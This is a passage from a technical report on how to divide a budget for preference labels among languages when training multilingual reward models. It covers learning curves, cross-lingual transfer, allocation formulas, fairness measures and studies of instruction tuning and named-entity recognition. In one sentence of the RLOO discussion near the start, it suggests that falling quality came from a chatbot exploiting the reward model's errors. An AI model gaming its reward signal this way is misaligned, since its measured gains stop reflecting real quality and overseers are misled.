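The next 7,800 comparisons per language added only half a point. Dang and colleagues report that the average win rate rose from 47.0% to 50.2% in this step. But the loss rate also rose, from 37.1% to 39.0%, and most of the net gain came from English.

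The formula for the share of the gap closed needs a fixed English score because the gap also shrinks when English gets worse. When the number of English comparisons fell from 50,000 to 2,200, the English score dropped by 10.5 points while the other languages gained 8. The gap disappeared, but more than half of the change came from the drop in English. Each English score is based on only 200 prompts and has a margin of error of about 12 points, so some of that drop may be chance.

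With RLOO, by contrast, having data in a language brought no visible advantage. After training on five languages, the 18 untrained languages scored 19.4, while the five trained ones averaged 15.7. However, the four datasets supply only the prompts for RLOO, and a single finished reward model scores all the answers, so the RLOO results don't show how many labels that reward model needed. They do suggest that more prompts cannot make up for a weak reward model. On the largest dataset, quality fell after half a pass through the data, possibly because the chatbot had learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

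The labels may also have been unusually easy to learn from. Each comparison paired a machine translation from English with an answer that a stronger model had written directly in the language. The reward model that labelled the comparisons marked the translated answer as worse 91% of the time. A chatbot could learn to avoid the style of translations from a few thousand examples and then gain little from more. If native speakers labelled pairs of fluent answers instead, the chatbot could keep improving over more examples.

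### A finer curve from instruction tuning

Dang and colleagues tested only two amounts of data in all 23 languages. Much more detailed curves exist for instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns from examples of good answers. In *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025) trained models on 10,000 English examples plus equal numbers in Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese, from none to 5,000 each. They tested the models in these languages and in Arabic, Korean and Portuguese, for which they added no examples.

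The table averages per-language scores for the 7-billion-parameter Aya model. GPT-4o graded instruction following from 1 to 5, and answers in the wrong language received a 1. The mathematics score is the share of problems solved.

| Task | Examples per added language | English | Four trained languages | Three untrained languages | Share of the English gap closed in the trained languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
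| Instructions | 0 | 4.19 | 3.62 | 3.49 | – |
| Instructions | 400 | 4.18 | 3.90 | 3.75 | 50% |
| Instructions | 2,000 | 4.19 | 3.88 | 3.67 | 46% |
| Instructions | 5,000 | 4.26 | 3.81 | 3.70 | 33% |
| Mathematics | 0 | 50% | 23% | 20% | – |
| Mathematics | 400 | 51% | 38% | 29% | 56% |
| Mathematics | 2,000 | 55% | 39% | 32% | 60% |
| Mathematics | 5,000 | 56% | 46% | 29% | 84% |

Scores for instruction following and summarisation both levelled off at around 400 examples per language. For instruction following, half of the gap with English remained. The summarisation score measures overlap with a reference summary and is not comparable across languages. Japanese scored 0.32 and English 0.30 before the model had trained on any Japanese summaries, so there was no meaningful gap with English to close.

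Mathematics scores improved up to 5,000 examples, so Shimabucoro and colleagues conclude that mathematics needs about 13 times as much data as the other tasks to reach its peak. But 5,000 was the largest amount they tried, so the true peak could require more. After the first 400 examples, each additional thousand closed about 6% of the original gap. The share closed at 5,000 examples is 84%, but it falls to 69% when measured against the improved English score of 56%.

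A 35-billion-parameter version of Aya levelled off at 200 to 400 examples per language on all three tasks. It had less to gain because its instruction gap was only 0.37 before any examples in other languages were added. With 200 examples per language, its average rating in the trained languages rose from 4.21 to 4.32.

Llama 3.1 8B started out weak in Japanese, and adding 5,000 Japanese examples did not close the gap with English. It scored 1.71 in Japanese without those examples and 2.35 with them, compared with 4.05 in English. Aya, a model of similar size, scored 3.48 in Japanese without any Japanese examples, so changing the base model raised the score almost three times as much as adding 5,000 examples.

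In instruction following, most of the benefit also reached languages with no examples of their own. By 400 examples per language, the trained languages had gained 0.29 and the untrained ones 0.27. The gap between the two groups was 0.13 at the start, 0.15 at 400 examples and 0.11 at 5,000. Shimabucoro and colleagues describe the gap as effectively constant across all three tasks.

The mathematics scores fit that description less well. The trained languages led by 3 points at the start, 7 at 2,000 examples and 17 at 5,000. Much of the last increase came from Korean, which fell from 34% to 18%. Single points on these curves are unreliable. In the 35-billion-parameter model, the Spanish mathematics score fell from 67% to 44% between 2,000 and 5,000 examples, even though Spanish was a trained language.

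The amount of data increased in all four added languages together, which limits what a developer can conclude about any one of them. At "400 examples", the model had seen 400 in Spanish and 1,200 across the other three, so the experiment cannot show how much Spanish would have improved with only its own 400. The other 1,200 probably accounted for a good part of the improvement, since untrained languages gained nearly as much on instructions.

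### Whether these numbers apply to reward models

A developer might read these results as advice to buy 400 comparisons per language. One reason not to is that a comparison contains much less information than a written answer. In instruction tuning, the model learns from every word of the answer. A preference label adds only which of two answers is better, which is at most one bit. If annotators pick the right answer with probability *q*, and either answer is equally likely to be the better one, the information in a label is:

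$$I(q)=1+q\log_2 q+(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

If a single annotator is right 77% of the time, as estimated earlier, this gives 0.22 bits. A majority of three annotators, right about 87% of the time, gives 0.43 bits. These figures do not show how many comparisons equal one written answer, because a reward model has already learned a lot about quality from its earlier training. But they fit the results of Lin and colleagues, whose chatbots were still improving after 8,000 comparisons.

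A developer can also get more information from the same number of comparisons by recording more about each one. *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement between annotators as a sign of how strong each preference was. On an existing dataset with four judgements per comparison, this method matched the accuracy of standard reward-model training with about 30% fewer comparisons. Using annotators' response times did not help. A developer who already pays three people per comparison should therefore keep each person's vote, not only the majority choice.

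A plateau may also come from the test. Suppose that the test labels are right with probability *q* and that their errors are unrelated to the reward model's. A reward model that is truly right with probability *r* then has a measured accuracy of:

$$(1-q)+(2q-1)\,r$$

With one annotator per test comparison, even a perfect reward model would score 77%, so the curve would flatten there however many good training labels the developer bought. The slope would also look too small, since a true gain of ten points would appear as 5.4 points, or about 7.3 with three votes per test comparison.

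*WorldPM* (2025) found a related pattern when training reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on growing amounts of preference data. Loss fell on tests containing deliberately flawed answers and on tests with well-defined answers, although the smallest model did not improve on any of the latter. Loss showed no clear trend on open-ended questions, where people's tastes differ, so a flat curve on chat comparisons is weak evidence that the model has stopped learning.

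The training labels can also cause a plateau, because more labels of one kind will not teach a model what those labels leave out. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) combined the *CARE* collection with a new Arabic dataset, cut to 30 comparisons per country to limit the effect of size. The new comparisons still added something *CARE* lacked. The study tested chatbots with multiple-choice questions, so it does not show how much reward accuracy would improve, but it suggests trying different prompts before giving up on a language whose curve has flattened.

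Some apparent plateaus may only be slow growth. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), smaller reward models learned from up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large reward model. The results fitted a curve that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which never becomes completely flat. On this curve, going from 6,000 to 60,000 comparisons brings 87% of the gain from 600 to 6,000 but takes ten times as many labels, so each label adds about one eleventh as much. On a chart with an ordinary horizontal axis, that looks much like a plateau.

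That experiment did not compare languages, and it used 300 comparisons for every prompt, so its smallest dataset covered only two prompts. A developer who collects one comparison per prompt would get much more varied prompts from 600 labels. The general shape of the experiment's results is more likely to apply than the exact numbers.

The instruction-tuning curves also come from languages with plenty of text online. Ghosal and colleagues found that a reward model did worse than chance on safety comparisons in Santali. For languages like Santali, the starting point is lower, and nobody has measured how quickly performance improves with more data. Llama's results in Japanese suggest that a poor base model can leave most of the gap open even after thousands of examples.

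Training on several tasks at once can also change the curve. When Shimabucoro and colleagues trained the smaller Aya model on all three tasks together, its average mathematics score fell from 23% with no added examples to 12% with 500 per language, and reached 34% only with 7,000. A reward model usually has to judge chat, mathematics and safety together, so it may not follow a curve measured on one task.

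A developer can plot a rough curve of accuracy against the number of labels without buying extra training labels. A developer with 1,000 comparisons in a language can train on the full set and on random subsets of 250 and 500, repeating each subset size several times with a new sample, and test every model on the same held-out comparisons. If accuracy rises by about the same amount with each doubling, going from 1,000 to 2,000 labels will probably bring a similar or slightly smaller gain. If one language's test set is too small to show a gain of that size, the developer can average the curves of several similar languages.

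## Computing an allocation from learning curves and transfer

A developer can calculate how to divide a budget among languages using three inputs for each language: a learning curve, even a rough one, the price of a label, and an estimate of how much the existing English labels already help. Nobody seems to have tried this on preference comparisons, so the worked cases below use made-up numbers, and the experiments come from other tasks, such as finding names in text.

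### The formula

Suppose a developer already has *E* English labels and buys *n_l* new labels in language *l*. Let *t_l* be the transfer rate, the fraction of an in-language label that one English label is worth. The language then has this effective number of labels:

$$m_l=n_l+t_lE$$

At a transfer rate of 0.025, for example, 40,000 English labels improve the model's performance in the language as much as 1,000 labels in that language. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer in the same units by calculating how much extra Python code a model would have needed to match one first trained on English text.

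Assume that the error, which is 1 minus reward accuracy, falls as a power of the effective number of labels:

$$e_l=a_l\,m_l^{-b}$$

Here *a_l* is larger in languages with harder comparisons, and *b* sets how quickly errors fall. If *b* is 0.3, doubling the effective labels cuts the error by 19%. With *w_l* for the importance of a language, *c_l* for the price of a label and *B* for the budget, the developer's problem is:

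$$\min_{n}\ \sum_l w_l\,a_l\,(n_l+t_lE)^{-b}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_l c_l\,n_l\le B,\quad n_l\ge 0$$

The solution comes from asking what the next unit of money would achieve in each language. Differentiating the weighted error and dividing by the price gives the marginal gain:

$$g_l=\frac{b\,w_l\,a_l}{c_l\,m_l^{\,1+b}}$$

If this gain is higher in Swahili than in Korean, moving a dollar from Korean to Swahili lowers the total error. Each move also shrinks the difference, because the gain falls as labels accumulate. At the optimum, every language that receives money has the same marginal gain. A language gets nothing if even its first label would achieve less than that, which happens when English labels already do enough there. Solving for the number of labels gives:

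$$n_l=\max\left(0,\ K\left(\frac{w_l\,a_l}{c_l}\right)^{1/(1+b)}-t_lE\right)$$

The constant *K* is the same for every language, and the developer raises it until the purchases use up the budget. Spending the money in small steps, each on the language with the highest current gain, gives the same allocation. *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues, 2022) proves that this greedy method is optimal when returns diminish and data from one group does not change the value of data from another. The paper also tests the method on random problems with two to ten groups whose data did affect each other's value, and the result approached the optimum as the steps got smaller.

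### A worked case

Suppose three languages, A, B and C, have equal label prices, equal weights and *a_l* = 1, with *b* = 0.3. The developer already has 40,000 English labels, which transfer to A, B and C at rates of 0.1, 0.025 and 0.0025. They are therefore worth 4,000 labels in A, 1,000 in B and 100 in C. The developer can afford 6,000 new labels.

All else being equal, the next label should go to the language with the fewest effective labels. The first 900 labels go to C, which brings it level with B. The developer splits the other 5,100 evenly between B and C, and both end with 3,550. A already has 4,000, so it gets no new labels unless the budget exceeds 6,900.

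| Purchase | Labels in A, B, C | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Accuracy in C | Summed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 91.7% | 87.4% | 74.9% | 0.460 |
| Optimum | 0, 2,550, 3,450 | 91.7% | 91.4% | 91.4% | 0.255 |
| Equal shares | 2,000 each | 92.6% | 90.9% | 89.9% | 0.265 |
| Everything in C | 0, 0, 6,000 | 91.7% | 87.4% | 92.7% | 0.282 |
| Everything in A | 6,000, 0, 0 | 93.7% | 87.4% | 74.9% | 0.440 |

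### Why equal shares come so close

Equal shares achieve 95% of the possible reduction in error, although a third of the labels go to a language that should get none. This is mainly because the early labels reduce error the most. The first 2,000 labels in C cut its error from 25.1% to 10.1%, and the next 1,450 cut it by only another 1.5 points. Equal shares cover the steep part of the curve in both B and C. The labels in A also lower its error by about one point.

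Average accuracy is 91.5% at the optimum and 91.2% with equal shares. A test with 500 comparisons in each language would be too small to detect this difference reliably, because its margin of error on the average is about 1.4 points. The difference looks larger in labelling cost, since equal shares would need about 7,170 labels to match the optimum, roughly a fifth more than the optimal allocation uses.

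Equal shares do worse when most of the languages are already well served. Suppose nine languages resemble A and one resembles C. An equal split of 6,000 labels gives the weak language 600 and achieves 78% of the possible reduction. The optimal split gives it about 4,100 labels and raises its accuracy to 91.8%, from 86.0% under the equal split.

They can also do badly when new labels help other languages, which the formula above ignores. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up project that labels satellite images from four countries. An image from one country is worth 0.3 of a local image in each of the others. Images from the third country cost twice as much, and those from the second are only half as useful for their own country as local images are elsewhere. Splitting all the money between the first and fourth countries gives the best average performance score, 21.4, compared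 with 18.8 for buying equal numbers of images from each country. Even the second country scores higher without any images of its own (17.3 rather than 16.7), because the money buys more images overall.

A flat optimum would also explain why the way the budget was divided among source languages made little difference in *Budget-Xfer*. Several source languages beat a single one there, but the single best source often ran out of data, so single-source runs used only 57% of the budget on average. This weakens the evidence for spreading labels. For sentiment in Swahili, where the best source (Hausa) had enough data to use the whole budget, the single source did better.

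### Choosing a goal

In the worked case, the split with the lowest average error is also the best one for the worst-served language, because all three languages have the same learning curve. When one language is harder, the best splits for these two goals can differ. The next table sets *a_l* to 1.5 in C, so that C has 50% more errors than the others at the same number of effective labels. The user-weighted goal assumes that 70% of users speak A, 25% speak B and 5% speak C.

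| Goal | Labels in A, B, C | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Accuracy in C | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 0, 2,000, 4,000 | 91.7% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 0.010 |
| Lowest user-weighted error | 2,800, 2,080, 1,120 | 92.9% | 91.0% | 82.2% | 0.027 |
| Best result in the worst language | 0, 460, 5,540 | 91.7% | 88.8% | 88.8% | 0.007 |

The Gini coefficient is a measure that economists use for inequality of incomes. It is 0 when every language has the same score and approaches 1 when a single language has all of it. For *L* languages with accuracies sorted from the lowest, *y*₁, to the highest, *y_L*, it is:

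$$G=\frac{1}{L}\left(L+1-2\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L}(L+1-i)\,y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}y_i}\right)$$

Weighting by users moves labels to the largest language, where each label helps least. Helping the worst language does the opposite, but it can substantially hurt other languages. In the table, it raises C by 1.1 points and lowers B by 2.2. This goal equalises errors rather than marginal gains, so the effective labels in a language are proportional to *a_l* to the power 1/*b*. A language that is 50% harder needs 3.9 times as many effective labels, compared with 1.4 times under the average goal.

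If part of the error comes from real disagreement among speakers, more labels cannot remove it, and a developer who always funds the worst language may spend the whole budget there. Cai and colleagues show something similar in a simulation of genetic risk scores for people of European and African descent. The simulated scores were always worse for the European group, so always buying samples from the worst group meant spending the whole budget on it, even after further samples had almost stopped helping. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (2020) proves that sampling from the worst group minimises the largest group loss, but only for convex problems, where training cannot get stuck in a poor solution, and training a neural reward model is not convex.

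Minimising the Gini coefficient gives the same split as the worst-language goal in this example. As a sole objective, it is seriously flawed because it counts any improvement in the best language as harm. Cai and colleagues make this objection to goals that penalise differences between groups. Such a goal can rank scores of 1, 1 and 1 above scores of 2, 3 and 4, although every group is better off with the latter. Minimising the Gini coefficient also favours the first set, which has a coefficient of 0, over the second, which has 0.15.

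They suggest giving extra weight to gains for the worst-performing languages while still counting every gain. The developer can do this by minimising the sum of squared errors. The same formula then applies with *b* doubled and *a_l* squared, and the allocation becomes 0, 1,670 and 4,330 labels, a modest shift towards C.

Anyone who reports the Gini coefficient for a reward model should first subtract 50 points from each language's accuracy, because random guessing would score 50%. In the original worked case, before any purchase, the coefficient is 0.044 on raw accuracy and 0.108 on accuracy above chance.

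### Prices, setup costs and label noise

When a label costs more in one language, the developer should buy fewer labels there but spend slightly more on them. If the price in C doubles in the original worked case, the best split becomes 0, 2,310 and 1,840 labels. The number of labels in C falls by almost half, while its share of the budget rises from 58% to 61%. When languages are similar, the best split is therefore closer to equal spending than to equal numbers of labels.

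Price differences within one platform may be small. For *Slice Tuner*, Tae and Whang (2020) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to find photographs of faces from eight demographic groups, and used the average time per photograph as the cost. The most expensive group cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest. The advertised wages for Finnish and Telugu annotators differ by much more.

The marginal rule is based only on the next label, so it doesn't account for setup costs. To include them, the developer can subtract the setup costs of each combination of languages from the budget, calculate the best split of the remainder, and keep the combination with the lowest error. In the original worked case, buying labels only in C gives a summed error of 0.282. Adding B reduces this error if setting up B costs less than about 2,700 labels, nearly half the budget.

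Labels also differ in reliability. Suppose annotators flip a random share *e* of them. A flipped label pushes the reward model the wrong way and cancels a correct one, so the average push shrinks to 1 − 2*e* of its size. The random scatter between labels stays about the same, and its effect on the average falls with the square root of the number of labels. To get an equally clear signal, the developer therefore needs more labels by a factor of about:

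$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

By the earlier estimates, a single annotator is wrong 23% of the time and a majority of three 13% of the time. These error rates multiply the number of labels needed by 3.4 and 1.8, respectively. The developer can account for this in the formula by replacing the price *c_l* with *c_l*/(1 − 2*e_l*)², the price of enough labels to equal one error-free label. Translated labels, which are cheaper than native ones but worth less, can be handled the same way.

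By the same arithmetic, collecting three votes on every training comparison seems a poor use of money. It takes 3.4 judgements to match one error-free label with single votes and 5.5 with majorities of three, so it is cheaper to collect single votes on more comparisons. This assumes that judgements are the main cost and that errors are random. If most annotators in a language prefer longer answers regardless of quality, more labels will only reinforce that preference in the reward model. Test sets still need several votes per comparison.

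### A test on Indian languages

*Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar, 2022) reports the fullest trial of this approach across languages. The task was named-entity recognition, which means marking the names of people, places and organisations in a text. The team could buy examples in seven languages (Bengali, English, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi, Tamil and Urdu) and tested the results in those seven and in Gujarati, Punjabi and Telugu.

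1. They trained a model on each of the seven languages separately and measured its score in all ten after every 320 examples.
2. For each of the 70 pairs of training and test language, they fitted a curve of the form *a* + *bx*⁻ᶜ, where *x* is the number of training examples.
3. A greedy algorithm then assigned the budget one example at a time. Each example went to the training language with the largest predicted gain, defined as the rise in the speaker-weighted score plus the fall in the Gini coefficient.
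4. They trained models on the resulting mixture and compared it with equal shares, English only and Hindi only.

The table gives the speaker-weighted score, where 100 means human performance in every language. XLM-R is a model trained on about 100 languages, and MuRIL mainly covers Indian languages.

| Budget | Model | English only | Hindi only | Equal shares | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | XLM-R | 54.0 | 66.2 | 65.4 | 65.3 |
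| 1,000 | MuRIL | 60.4 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 73.6 |
| 5,000 | XLM-R | 59.4 | 74.4 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| 5,000 | MuRIL | 65.4 | 74.8 | 78.2 | 78.3 |
| 10,000 | XLM-R | 59.0 | – | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| 10,000 | MuRIL | 70.5 | – | 79.6 | 79.9 |

In the table from Khanuja and colleagues, the greedy method scores higher than equal shares in three of the six cases, ties in one and scores lower in two, and the difference is never more than 0.5 points. The Gini coefficients of the two methods are identical to two decimal places. The table therefore does not support the paper's claim, as a comparison with equal shares, that the greedy method gives a higher score in five of the six cases and a lower Gini coefficient at every budget. The large differences are between these methods and English alone, since 1,000 examples in equal shares give better results than 10,000 English ones with both models.

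The two methods scored alike because their allocations were nearly the same. With MuRIL and 10,000 examples, the greedy allocation ranged from 1,308 in Bengali to 1,545 in Urdu, compared with 1,429 per language under equal shares. Hindi, with 692 million speakers, received 1,396 examples, and Malayalam, with 36 million, received 1,406. Speaker weights had little effect because examples in any of the languages also improved Hindi. The allocation was less even at 5,000 examples, with 484 in Urdu and 848 in Tamil, but the score still differed from that of equal shares by only 0.1 points.

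The algorithm also tends towards equal shares because it ignores overlap between languages. Each curve comes from training on one language alone, so the predicted gain from Marathi is the same whether or not the developer has already bought thousands of examples in Hindi. If data in the two languages improves the model in much the same way, the algorithm counts that benefit twice.

The Gini coefficient could hardly have distinguished between the methods either. Khanuja and colleagues calculated it over 23 languages and gave the 13 without test data a score of zero. Even identical scores in the ten tested languages would give a coefficient of 13/23, or 0.57, and the measured values all lie between 0.58 and 0.61.

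Some of the fitted curves also level off at impossible scores. The score cannot exceed 1, but the curve for MuRIL trained and tested on Bengali levels off at 1.2, and the curve for XLM-R trained on Marathi and tested on Urdu levels off at 5.2. Such curves can describe the range the team measured, but they can't predict what a much larger budget would achieve.

### A scaling law for groups

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, studied the same question for groups within a population, such as older and younger patients. Their scaling law for the error in group *g* is:

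$$e_g\approx\sigma_g^2\,n_g^{-p}+\tau_g^2\,n^{-q}+\delta_g$$

The number of examples from the group is *n_g*, the total from all groups is *n*, and *δ_g* is the error that no amount of data removes. If the exponents are the same for every group and *γ_g* is the group's share of the population, the share of the data that minimises the average error over the population is:

$$\alpha_g=\frac{(\gamma_g\,\sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_k(\gamma_k\,\sigma_k^2)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

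The exponent in the allocation formula above gives small groups more than their share of the population. If three equally hard groups make up 70%, 25% and 5% of the population and all have *p* = 0.3, their best shares of the data are 63%, 29% and 8%. Splitting labels in proportion to users therefore gives small languages too few, even for a developer who cares only about the average user.

Under Rolf and colleagues' law, every group with a positive *σ_g* gets some labels, because data from other groups lowers the error through a separate term and never replaces the group's own data. But in the effective-labels formula, English labels substitute for in-language ones, so a language with enough transfer gets no labels of its own.

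Reward models probably fall between the two. Lin and colleagues' chatbots needed far fewer comparisons in a new language after training on related ones, which looks like substitution. But English comparisons cannot teach a model preferences that English speakers do not have. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) allows for this with a "transfer gap", the part of the error that more data from elsewhere does not reduce. Doubling the English labels therefore may not double their value in Korean, so it is safer to estimate *t_lE* as a single number for the English data already in hand.

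The transfer rate also changes with the amount of target data and the size of the model. In Hernandez and colleagues' experiments, using ten times as much Python code multiplied the value of transfer from English text by 1.5, and using a model ten times larger multiplied it by 2.4. These models predicted code, so the same multipliers may not apply to preferences, but a transfer rate measured on a small reward model may well be too low for a large one.

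Transfer can even be negative. Rolf and colleagues trained a model on photographs of skin lesions from several studies. Leaving out the largest study, which contributed 7,401 of the 16,965 images, raised the model's score on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905, where 1 is perfect.

Across five datasets, including book reviews and census records, they found the same flat optimum as in the worked case. The average error changed little over a wide range of allocations, but the errors of individual groups often changed a lot. In the original worked case with the 70/25/5 weights, equal shares and shares proportional to users both give a user-weighted accuracy of 92.1%, but accuracy in C is 89.9% with equal shares and 83.4% with proportional ones. A developer can therefore often help the smallest language while hardly reducing average accuracy.

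Raising a group's share of the data sometimes has little or no effect even on that group's own results. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) describes experiments where this happened and proposes that the share matters more when the model's internal representations keep the groups further apart. If this holds for languages, a developer could check how separate the languages are in the model's representations before paying for any labels.

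### What a pilot can reveal

To use any of these formulas, a developer first has to buy some labels and fit the curves. Measuring the existing reward model's error in each language is not enough, because the same error can have different causes. In C, the error before any purchase is 25% because English labels transfer badly. Another language might have the same error because its comparisons are three times as hard, even though the English labels are worth 4,000 of its own. The first new label would then be worth 40 times as much in C as in the other language.

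A small pilot can separate the two cases. With 300 labels, the error falls by 8.5 points in C and by 0.5 points in the other language. The pilot cannot measure the flatter curves, because 300 labels lower the error by only 1.0 point in B and 0.2 points in A, and a test with 500 comparisons would not detect changes that small.

Exact curves are also very hard to estimate from small samples. Rolf and colleagues simulated a pilot with 2,500 Goodreads reviews from each of two genres, then used the fitted curves to choose the split of a new dataset that would minimise error in the worse-served genre. On average over ten trials, this did better than equal shares or population shares. But the recommended share for one genre varied widely with the random choice of pilot reviews. It ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new dataset of 5,000, and from 0.002% to 82% for one of 40,000, eight times the size of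 the pilot.

The assumption of a common exponent did not hold either. Across the five datasets, the fitted exponents for a group's own data ranged from 0.018 to 0.54. Allocations under the worst-group goal are especially sensitive to such errors because they depend on a language's difficulty raised to the power 1/*b*.

The average goal is less sensitive to errors in estimated transfer. If the developer in the original worked case overestimates transfer to C tenfold, and so buys 3,000 labels each in B and C, the summed error rises only from 0.2552 to 0.2558. It rises more, to 0.266, if the developer believes that English labels are worth 100 labels in A rather than 4,000, and so buys 2,300 in A, 1,400 in B and 2,300 in C. This is slightly worse than equal shares. Fitted curves can therefore produce a worse allocation than equal shares when they are badly wrong for a language that needs no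 labels of its own.

Tae and Whang had the same trouble with small groups, whose curves changed as more data arrived. They bought data in batches and refit the curves after each one, which gave lower and more even errors than calculating the allocation once at the start.

Refitting takes many training runs. Ten groups, ten dataset sizes and five rounds of fitting would need 500 runs if each run reduced the data of only one group. Tae and Whang cut this to about 50 by reducing the data of all groups at once. With languages, this saves computing time but mixes the effect of a language's own labels with the effect of other languages' labels. The instruction-tuning experiments of Shimabucoro and colleagues have the same problem.

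Spending part of the budget on pilot labels barely increases the summed error, because the labels remain useful for training. If the developer buys 300 labels in each of A, B and C and then divides the rest as well as possible, the summed error is 0.2557, almost the same as the optimum. The pilot's main added expense is setting up annotation in a language that turns out to need no more labels.

Khanuja and colleagues fitted their curves to the full training sets, with 5,000 examples in Hindi and 20,000 in English, and then used the curves to divide budgets as small as 1,000. No developer could justify such a large pilot, because buying that many labels in every language would already provide most of the labels the curves were meant to help choose. With a budget of a few thousand labels, it makes more sense to use the pilot only to find languages where error is large and falling fast, drop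 those where English labels already work well, and divide the money about equally among the rest.

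## Choosing which languages to label

A developer who serves fifty languages can't afford to set up even a small pilot in each one. Before dividing the money, they have to decide how many languages to label and which ones, and leave the rest to cross-lingual transfer.

### A few languages in depth or many thinly

Debnath, Rajabi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards More Equitable Question Answering Systems*, tested this choice under a fixed budget, though on question answering rather than preferences. The model had to find the words in a passage that answer a question. They first trained multilingual BERT, an early multilingual language model, on English questions and their machine translations. They then added 4,500 new examples in one language, 1,500 in each of three, or 500 in every language. They ran the one-language version seven times, with a different language each time, and the three-language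 version seven times, with randomly chosen languages.

The scores measure overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages cover Arabic, Bengali, Finnish, Indonesian, Russian, Swahili and Telugu.

| New examples | Average score | Standard deviation across languages | Best language minus worst | Languages in training | Languages not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 7.7 | 30.2 | – | 61.4 |
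| 4,500 in one language | 72.3 | 5.3 | 17.1 | 77.1 | 71.3 |
| 1,500 in each of three | 74.5 | 6.3 | 18.6 | 78.9 | 68.5 |
| 500 in every language | 78.7 | 3.9 | 11.1 | 78.6 | – |
| 4,500 in every language | 79.9 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 79.9 | – |

Spreading the examples over every language gave the best average and the most even results. It came within 1.2 points of the last row, which needs about eight times as many examples. The one-language and three-language rows also look more even than they should, because each language's score is averaged over seven runs before the languages are compared. Telugu's score had a standard deviation of more than 12 points across those runs.

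Languages with no examples of their own did no better when the training data covered three languages than when it covered one. The benefit of spreading therefore seems to come from giving each language a few examples, not from stronger transfer to the others. (The paper counts eight languages in the even split, but 4,500 examples at 500 each makes nine. The ninth is probably Korean, which the team left out of the results because of a text-encoding problem.)

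Setup could have used up about four fifths of the budget before spreading examples across languages lost its advantage. With only 100 examples per language, and without the translated questions, the average was still 71.7, close to the 72.3 for 4,500 examples in one language.

Debnath and colleagues also considered how their source dataset, which has about 87,000 examples in nine languages, could have covered more languages with the same effort. With 4,000 test and 500 training examples per language, it could have covered 19. They estimate an average score of about 78 over those 19 languages, compared with 74 if nine have plenty of training data and ten have none. However, test sets take eight ninths of the examples in this plan, so shrinking them would free far more money for new languages than shrinking the training sets would.

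Results on preference data mostly agree. In Dang and colleagues' DPO experiment, spreading the same number of comparisons over 23 languages instead of five helped the languages that would otherwise have had none. *Themis* (2026) reports that, at a fixed dataset size, reward models that judge computer code did better when trained on all programming languages than when trained only on the most common ones, or only on Python or Java. But programmers largely agree on what makes code good in any programming language, while Korean and Swahili speakers may not agree on what makes a conversation good.

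### Adding languages without thinning the data

Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, varied the number of languages while holding the data per language fixed. They trained five Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 22 mixtures of up to ten languages for each of two tasks, a total of 220 training runs. One task was school mathematics, with 10,000 worked problems per language. The other, with about 3,000 examples per language, was API calling, in which the model turns a request into a correctly formatted command for a software tool. Every language had translations of the same examples, so adding a language added no new content.

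The table shows what happened when they added one other language to English.

| Test language | Median gain, API calling | Median gain, mathematics | Share of cases with any gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 points | 3.4 points | 75.0% |
| Another language, included in training | 9.3 points | 8.4 points | 87.5% |
| Another language, not in training | 3.4 points | 1.6 points | 74.4% |

Adding more languages generally improved results further or did no harm. The only clear exception was the smallest model, which got slightly worse at API calling with more than four or five languages.

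The researchers then tested whether a broad mixture can replace data in the test language by comparing models trained on English plus the test language with models trained on up to nine other languages. For Spanish and Japanese, the nine-language mixture did at least as well in every case with the two largest models. For Bengali and Swahili, it matched training on English plus the test language in only 62.5% of cases and never beat it. Even these matches are weak evidence, because the mathematics test has only 250 problems and can't reliably detect differences of a few points.

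Their regression over all the runs suggests that a language gains more from its own data than from a larger number of training languages. Including the test language in training raised accuracy by about 9 points, while the coefficient for the number of languages implies that going from one language to ten raised it by about 3.6 points.

This experiment does not show how to spend a fixed budget, because training on ten languages used ten times as many examples as training on one. Dhaliwal and colleagues could add languages cheaply because they used translations, but a developer buying native labels pays for each label.

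### Predicting transfer from facts about languages

If some languages will get no labels, it helps to know which labelled languages would serve them best. Researchers usually predict this from four kinds of evidence:

- **Typological distance** compares languages by features such as word order and sounds. Databases such as URIEL store these features as lists of numbers. The distance between lists *a* and *b* is 1 − *a*·*b*/(|*a*||*b*|), which is 0 when they have the same pattern.
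- **Script** matters because a model can reuse what it has learned about written words only if it recognises the characters.
- **Shared vocabulary** is the share of words, or pieces of words, that appear in text from both languages.
- **Pretraining data** indicates how well the underlying model already knows each language.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning*, built LangRank, a tool that learns to weigh such evidence. They trained models on many pairs of languages, ranked the source languages by how well they worked for each target, and fitted decision trees to predict this ranking from each pair's features. To test the tool, they held out one language at a time and scored how well LangRank placed the best sources in its top three, with 100 for a perfect ranking.

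| Task | Best single feature | LangRank, language distances only | LangRank, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English | 29.2 | 32.6 | 51.1 |
| Matching names to an encyclopedia | 50.9 | 58.1 | 63.0 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 15.7 | 16.6 | 28.9 |
| Analysing sentence structure | 52.3 | 59.6 | 65.0 |

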